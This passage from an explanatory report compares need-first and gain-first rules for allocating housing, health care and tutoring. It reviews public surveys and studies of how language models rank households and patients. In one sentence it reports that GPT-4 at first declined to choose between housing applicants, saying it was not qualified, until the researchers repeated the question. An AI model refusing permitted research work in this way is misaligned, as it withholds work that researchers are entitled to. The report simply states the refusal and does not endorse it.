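These weights multiply gains, so a treatment that does nothing gets no credit however ill the patients are. They are also modest. NICE's highest weight would not put A ahead of B in the earlier example, which requires a weight of 2.5. Sharma and Wilder found that ranking people by risk usually required weighting gains to high-risk people at least 4.5 times as heavily as gains to low-risk people. A published weight is also easier to debate than the curves in the American lung score. But England's stepped weights create arbitrary boundaries, since losing slightly more than 18 years raises the weight from 1.2 to 1.7.

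### Need thresholds and reserved shares

A simpler way to combine the two principles is to set a limit on how well off a person can be and rank everyone below it by gain. With a limit of 50, the good goes to Ben, and with a limit of 30 it goes to Ana, who would gain more than Dee. To apply the limit, the agency only needs to know whether each applicant is below it, which is easier than measuring exactly how badly off they are. But everyone below the limit gets equal weight and everyone above it gets none. With a limit of 50, someone at 51 who would gain 40 points gets nothing, while Ben, who is at 40 and would gain 35, gets the good.

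The Kenyan programme already had such a limit. It accepted only households with thatched roofs, which made up 35–40% of the total. Even the more affected half of these households lived on about $2.50 a day, so ranking them by gain would still have directed the money to very poor people. The Washington clinics that ranked patients by gain did so only among the 30% at highest risk. Ranking by gain is much easier to defend within such a limit than across a whole population, but a generous limit does almost nothing to protect the very worst off.

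Another approach reserves a fixed share of the supply for each group. Moon and Guha (2026) compare this with strict ranking in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*. Suppose 100 people are in the highest category of need and 300 in the next.

| Places | Strict ranking: chance in the first and second category | 70% and 30% of places reserved: chance in the first and second category |
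|---|---|---|
| 130 | 100% and 10% | 91% and 13% |
| 103 | 100% and 1% | 72% and 10% |

Under strict ranking, losing 27 places makes people in the first category 100 times as likely to get help as those in the second, up from 10 times. With reserved shares, they remain seven times as likely. Moon and Guha show that relative gaps under strict ranking can grow without limit as supply shrinks. This could heavily disadvantage an ethnic group whose members are mostly in the second category. The absolute gap under strict ranking grows much less, from 90 to 99 percentage points. But with 103 places, reserved shares leave out about 28 people in the greatest need, all of whom strict ranking would have served.

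A reserve can reduce the number of people served when the priority group is hard to reach. Breugem and Van Wassenhove studied family-planning organisations, whose donors often require a minimum share of clients to be young, poor or otherwise in great need. Using data from a large organisation, they confirmed that such targets can make this reduction substantial. A clinic with 1,000 hours, for example, could serve 1,000 clients in town at one hour each, but only 250 in a remote village at four hours each.

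| Minimum share from villages | Village clients | Town clients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 125 | 500 | 625 |
| 50% | 200 | 200 | 400 |

Raising the target from 20% to 50% reaches 75 more villagers and 300 fewer townspeople. If villagers gain much more from each visit because they have no other clinic, the drop in total clients overstates the loss. But an organisation can raise its percentage of villagers merely by turning townspeople away. Reserving a fixed number of places for villagers removes that incentive.

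### Different help for different people

Ranking everyone for a single good makes need and benefit conflict more than they have to. If cash does little for an elderly widow who cannot start a business, a regular pension or help at home might do more. Haushofer and colleagues suggest giving cash to those who benefit most from it while working to remove whatever prevents the most deprived from benefiting. They compare this to the economist Jonathan Morduch's view that the poorest households should get other kinds of help if credit does little for them.

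*Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, the Los Angeles study, gives an agency with several services a method for working out who should get what. The method takes each person's predicted outcome with a service and subtracts an estimate of what the same unit of that service could achieve for somebody else.

In the case of Eli and Fay, suppose the flat is priced at 10 points and the rent help is free. Eli then does better with the rent help (28 points, against 30 − 10 = 20 for the flat), and Fay does better with the flat (25 − 10 = 15, against 5 for the rent help). This assignment also gives the largest total gain. An agency that wanted to favour the worse off could multiply each person's gain by a welfare weight before subtracting the price.

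Caseworkers may prefer rules they can apply without a computer. Kube (2023) proposes combining predictions for individual households into priority rules for whole subgroups, using St. Louis as a test case. A community could then set limits in advance on how much efficiency or equity it was willing to give up, and check the results against those limits. Such rules lose some of the detail in the predictions, but an applicant can find out which rule applied to her and dispute it.

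All of this depends on the other services actually existing. If a government stops giving cash to widows because they gain less from it, and the pension meant to replace it never arrives, the widows just come last under a gain-first rule.

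## What people and language models choose when need and benefit conflict

An agency that gives extra weight to the worst off has to decide how much, and it can ask the public. Researchers have asked people to choose between applicants, and between methods of choosing them. They have since asked language models similar questions, because overstretched agencies may be tempted to let a chatbot do some of the ranking.

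### One place, two households

For *Just Resource Allocation?* (2022), Kube, Das and colleagues recruited 458 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. They asked participants to imagine that St. Louis had one place in transitional housing and two homeless households that could use it. The household that didn't get the place would go to an emergency shelter.

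The survey had three parts. First, participants read short descriptions of households, with details such as income and disability, and guessed how likely each was to need homelessness services again within two years. Half of them first studied examples showing a computer model's predictions. Next, participants chose between the households in each of ten pairs. Half saw only descriptions, while the others also saw whether the model rated each household's risk as low, medium or high, both in the shelter and in transitional housing. Finally, everyone chose between the households in 12 more pairs using only the ratings.

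In the last part, the researchers gave 179 participants no goal. Of these, 94 consistently chose the household with the lower risk in transitional housing, 67 consistently chose the one with the higher risk in the shelter, and 18 did neither. "Consistently" meant scoring at least 7 out of 10 for one of the two principles. 90% of participants met that standard, compared with only about 40% of simulated people choosing at random. So most people follow a principle when they can see the predictions, but they differ on which one.

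The larger group chose by final level, which is not the same as gain. Kube and colleagues considered testing gain too, but found it hard to isolate with only three risk bands. Suppose one household would be at high risk in both the shelter and transitional housing, and another would be at medium risk in the shelter and low risk in transitional housing. The second household has both the better final level and the larger gain, so some of the 94 may have been choosing by gain. The survey instructions also blurred the distinction. The researchers told a separate group of participants to be "efficient" and explained that this meant helping whoever would benefit most compared with the shelter, but they scored efficiency by final level.

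### What the predictions changed

Participants who had already seen predictions in the first or second part were much more likely to put outcomes first in the third.

| Predictions seen before the last part | Outcome-first | Need-first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 23 |
| In the first part only | 28 | 12 |
| In the second part only | 27 | 18 |
| In both | 27 | 14 |

About a third of those who had seen no predictions put outcomes first (12 of 35), compared with about two-thirds of those who had seen them (82 of 126). Who saw predictions was random, so the predictions probably caused the difference, though the group that saw none is small. The researchers infer that the population divides roughly equally into people who always favour need, people who always favour outcomes, and people who switch from need to outcomes after seeing predictions. This is plausible, but it assumes that predictions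 move nobody from outcomes to need, and the survey measured each person's principle only once.

The second part of the survey shows a different effect. When participants saw only descriptions, those who later turned out to be need-first and outcome-first made almost identical choices. They picked the household with the better outcome in 4.4 and 4.1 of the ten pairs respectively. With risk ratings, the averages moved apart to 2.7 and 6.8. People apparently struggled to tell from a description who was most at risk, and the ratings let them act on what they cared about. (Some of the difference may be habit, because people who had settled on a principle in the second part could simply repeat it in the third.)

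Software that shows caseworkers predicted outcomes could therefore have two unintended effects. It might draw some caseworkers away from an official policy of serving the most vulnerable. It might also make each caseworker more consistent but increase the differences between them, so that a family's chances depend more on who handles its case.

How much this matters depends on how often the two principles conflict. The researchers repeatedly drew households at random from the St. Louis records and counted how often the need-first and outcome-first choices differed.

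| How the risk is shown | Choosing between two households | Choosing between five |
|---|---|---|
| Three bands | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Ten bands | 13.4% | 16.4% |
| Exact probabilities | 33.5% | 63.1% |

With three bands, households often tie, and either choice is then acceptable. The second part of the survey therefore used pairs of a kind that would come up only about once in 67 random draws. Exact probabilities produce far more conflict, but some of it comes from differences too small to be meaningful. For example, the St. Louis model can't reliably distinguish a 41% risk from a 42% risk.

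The participants were also overwhelmingly white and male, and were members of the public, not caseworkers. The researchers wanted to repeat the experiment with caseworkers, who may well choose differently. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier analysis in which caseworkers using their own judgement sometimes favoured less vulnerable households, but achieved larger gains when they gave out intensive services. This looks closer to gain-first than to either principle in the survey.

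### Parents, tutors and algorithms

In November 2021, a nationally representative survey asked Americans about a school district with too few tutors for the pupils who had fallen behind during the pandemic. In *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*, Johnson and Zhang (2025) analyse the answers of 4,378 people who were or had been parents of school-age children. The district was considering an algorithm, much like Wisconsin's warning system, that predicted which pupils would have to repeat ninth grade. Each parent compared the algorithm with one other method, chosen at random.

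Most parents thought the algorithm was fairer than each alternative. The share was 81% when the alternative was a weighted lottery, 61% when it was a simple rule based on income and test scores, and 54% to 56% when it was school counsellors' judgement or requests from parents. Of parents with a college degree, 70% thought the algorithm was fairer than parents' requests, compared with 40% of those who had not gone beyond high school. Conservatives preferred parents' requests by about two to one.

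The survey compared ways of finding pupils in need and did not cover whether need should come first. But the reasons parents gave show how easily people confuse the two principles. One parent preferred the algorithm to the lottery because it would select "the students most likely to benefit". Another pointed out that a lottery might pick pupils who would never graduate, and thought the algorithm would find those who would make better use of a tutor. The algorithm did nearly the opposite, picking out the pupils most likely to fail, so these parents supported a tool based on need because they expected it to favour those who would benefit most. A parent who favoured requests also argued from benefit, saying that tutoring is less likely to be wasted on a child whose family is involved.

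The researchers then told parents that the algorithm had wrongly given low need ratings to pupils who often changed schools, many of them from poorer families. Among parents who had thought the algorithm fairer, 37% now said the district should not use it. The share was about 44% among those with a high-school education or less, who were closer to the pupils harmed, and 34% among college graduates. An agency that consults mainly educated, well-off people could therefore easily underestimate the objections to its system.

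### What public preferences can justify

Public agencies spend public money, so public opinion about fairness should carry some weight. There are serious arguments for both need-first and gain-first allocation, so if most people steadily favoured one of them for housing, that would be a decent reason for a housing agency to adopt it. An agency can also learn from public opinion what it needs to explain. The hostility to lotteries, for example, suggests that a philosopher's argument for drawing lots may not reassure the people who lose.

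In the household experiment, however, most people who saw predictions made the opposite choice from most people who did not. Those who saw them knew more, so an agency might prefer their choice. But showing people predictions of who will return to homelessness services also suggests to them that returns are what matters, and someone who cares more about which family spends the winter in a shelter has not necessarily misunderstood anything.

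*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a qualitative study of how lay people would allocate kidneys, questions the common assumption that people have stable, well-defined moral preferences that a survey can discover. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) cites earlier research in which disagreement and hesitation were widespread even under controlled conditions. If people form their views as they answer, the wording and order of the questions will affect their conclusions.

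Even a stable preference may not show an agency how much weight to give need. A health service that gives extra weight to severe illness has to know how much total health people would give up to help the most severely ill. Suppose people think it equally good to give one healthy year to each of ten severely ill patients or to each of 17 mildly ill ones. The implied weight is 1.7, the highest that England uses. To find this weight, a survey has to vary the number of patients or the size of the gain until people change their choice. The housing survey used only broad risk bands, so we can't use it to estimate how much total benefit the 67 need-first participants would have given up.

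Some questions are not matters of preference. A vote can't establish whether tutoring helps the pupils who are furthest behind. A majority's approval also wouldn't make it fair to overlook children who change schools often just because most voters' children don't.

### Language models and the same ten pairs

Pokharel and colleagues gave eight language models the ten pairs from the second part of the housing survey and asked about each pair ten times. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, two versions of GPT-4, two of Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and a version of DeepSeek R1. GPT-4 at first replied that it was not qualified to decide, but the researchers repeated the question until it chose.

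When the models saw only the risk ratings, each kept closely to one principle. Seven favoured the household with the better outcome, while the eighth, GPT-3.5 Turbo, chose the more vulnerable household 94% of the time. When the models saw only descriptions, they usually gave the same answer each time they saw the same pair, but they followed no clear principle across pairs. The human participants had been similarly inconsistent. Adding the ratings to the descriptions moved nearly every model towards the principle it had followed with ratings alone.

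Asking a model to predict the outcomes before choosing had little effect on its choices, whereas seeing predictions had led many human participants to give more weight to outcomes. The comparison is loose because the models made their own predictions, while most of the human participants saw someone else's.

These results show a fairly stable preference for good outcomes when the information is simple. But the pairs came from the human experiment, so they also can't separate a preference for a higher final level from a preference for a larger gain.

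### Ranking real households

Pokharel and colleagues also had language models rank households for a waiting list, which is harder than judging ten pairs. The models used questionnaires that homeless people in St. Louis had completed between 2021 and 2024. To keep the answers confidential, the researchers used only small models that could run on their own computers, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B. Each model compared about 40% of all possible pairs of households, and an algorithm combined the results into a ranking. Households ranked higher if they won more comparisons, especially against other highly ranked households.

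The researchers ran the whole process twice with each model. A correlation of 1 means both runs produced the same order, and 0 means the two orders were unrelated.

| Households | Llama 3 8B | DeepSeek 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 325 single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| 698 families | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| 561 young people | 0.20 | 0.03 |

So a family near the top of Llama's first list could be almost anywhere on its second. The rankings were also only weakly related to the two scores that St. Louis used, the VI-SPDAT and a measure of medical frailty. Correlations with the VI-SPDAT ranged from −0.20 to 0.22. They were negative in all six comparisons for Llama and positive in all six for DeepSeek, so the models differed from each other.

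The unstable rankings are a serious fault, but disagreement with the official scores is harder to interpret. The VI-SPDAT did little better than a random guess at predicting harm in Los Angeles, so agreement with it would prove little. The prompt also asked which household to prioritise for transitional housing, and the researchers treated each choice as a judgement about vulnerability. A model that selected for good outcomes would rank vulnerable households low. This might explain Llama's negative correlations, but the rankings are too unstable to be sure.

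The researchers also compared the rankings with caseworkers' decisions. For single adults, the VI-SPDAT ranked someone who received intensive housing help above someone who did not about 69% of the time, compared with 62% for Llama and little more than half for DeepSeek. For families and young people, none of the rankings did much better than chance. Placements depend heavily on what is vacant that week, so no ranking could have matched these decisions closely.

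### Contradictions and unstable rankings

The same researchers returned to these households in *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) and added 500 emergency patients from a Boston hospital. They separated two kinds of inconsistency. A model can contradict itself within a single run by putting A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A. It can also produce different rankings in different runs. The second kind can occur without the first. A program that shuffled the households at the start of each run and answered every question from that order would never contradict itself within a run, but its rankings would be unrelated from one run to the next.

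They measure contradictions with

ζ = 1 − (number of circular triples) / (largest possible number)

where a circular triple is a set of three cases like A, B and C. In a long list, at most about a quarter of all triples can be circular, so a ζ of 0.8 means that about 5% of them are. Coin tossing would make about 25% circular. For differences between runs, they use a standard measure called Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0.9 when they put 95% of pairs in the same order.

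The models were Llama 3 8B, a small version of DeepSeek R1, and Qwen 2.5 7B. Converted into percentages, the results for three of the four datasets are:

| Cases | Measure | DeepSeek | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 698 families | circular triples | 4.6% | 3.4% | 5.2% |
| | pairs in the same order in both runs | 94% | 94% | 97% |
| 561 young people | circular triples | 3.7% | 2.1% | 4.0% |
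| | pairs in the same order in both runs | 94% | 96% | 96% |
| 500 emergency patients | circular triples | 4.0% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| | pairs in the same order in both runs | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Llama's answers contradicted each other least, and Qwen's rankings changed least between runs. The researchers conclude that an agency should check both kinds of consistency before choosing a model. That is good advice, but the differences between runs are tiny except among the families, and the three models are practically tied on emergency patients.

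In the earlier study, Llama 3 8B produced correlations of 0.13 to 0.25 between runs for the same households, but in this one its τ ranged from 0.88 to 0.92. The researchers had revised the prompt to improve consistency, defined vulnerability, asked for a short explanation and used a setting that makes answers less random. Much of the earlier inconsistency therefore probably came from how they had used the model. An agency that types a casual question into a chatbot may get answers as inconsistent as those in the earlier study.

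The later study tests whether models can apply a given criterion consistently, so it can't show which principle they prefer. It also does not report whether the models' emergency rankings agreed with the triage nurses' scores. Its housing prompt defines vulnerability in a strange way for choosing whom to help, because a household counts as more vulnerable if it is more likely to need services again *after receiving assistance*. Suppose one household has a 90% chance of returning without help and a 20% chance with it, while another's chances are 60% and 50%. The first is worse off without help and would gain far more from assistance, but under the prompt's definition the model should rank the second as more vulnerable. An agency that housed the top-ranked households would tend to choose those for which housing worked least well.

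### Models that prefer equal shares

Two experiments from August 2026 tested a wider range of models and found steadier preferences. In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, 208 invented cases based on real rare diseases. Each case offered two medically defensible actions, such as serving the patient or protecting fair access for others. All 11 models favoured justice over benefiting the patient, avoiding harm and respecting the patient's wishes. Within justice, they strongly favoured equal distribution over giving priority to greater need.

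Agreement among 11 models from seven organisations is unlikely to be due to chance. But the preference depended on who was deciding in each case. The models leaned towards justice when a committee was in charge, towards the patient's benefit when clinicians were, and towards the patient's wishes when the patient was. About 60% of the cases that named a decision-maker named a committee, so a different mix of decision-makers might have produced a weaker result. The preference for equal shares over need may also partly reflect how often the cases offered each option.

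Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, tested 12 models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama families. In their main scenario, two patients needed the same kidney, and one had a history of heavy drinking, drug use, smoking or poor diet. Models and people held that patient almost equally responsible for the behaviour, with average ratings of 4.43 and 4.42 on a five-point scale. But most people gave the kidney to the other patient, while the models usually chose to allocate it at random. Longer reasoning before answering, if anything, made the models more likely to choose random allocation. Hosseini and colleagues take this as evidence of a stable commitment rather than a failure to think the case through.

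Neither experiment set need directly against benefit, but they suggest that models often avoid ranking people when they can. Pokharel and colleagues did not let models avoid this in the ten housing pairs, so a model that consistently chose the better outcome there might have drawn lots if allowed. The models would then differ from the American parents who strongly disliked the tutoring lottery, although those parents were rejecting chance in favour of a method for identifying need.

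A better test would also separate a model's predictions from its values. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) does this for emergency care by asking a model, in separate queries, how likely a patient is to need it and whether to recommend it. If the model recommends emergency care whenever its estimate is above 10%, it is in effect treating a missed emergency as nine times as bad as an unnecessary visit.

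Researchers could use the same approach for housing. Suppose a model predicts that a place would cut one household's risk of returning to homelessness from 80% to 60% and another's from 50% to 20%. If the model chooses the first household, it gives each percentage point of that household's gain at least 1.5 times as much weight as each point of the other's. A model whose implied weight stayed near 2 across many such pairs would have a stable preference for need, while one whose weight jumped between 0.5 and 3 for similar households would not. Some pairs would also have to separate the size of a household's gain from its final risk.
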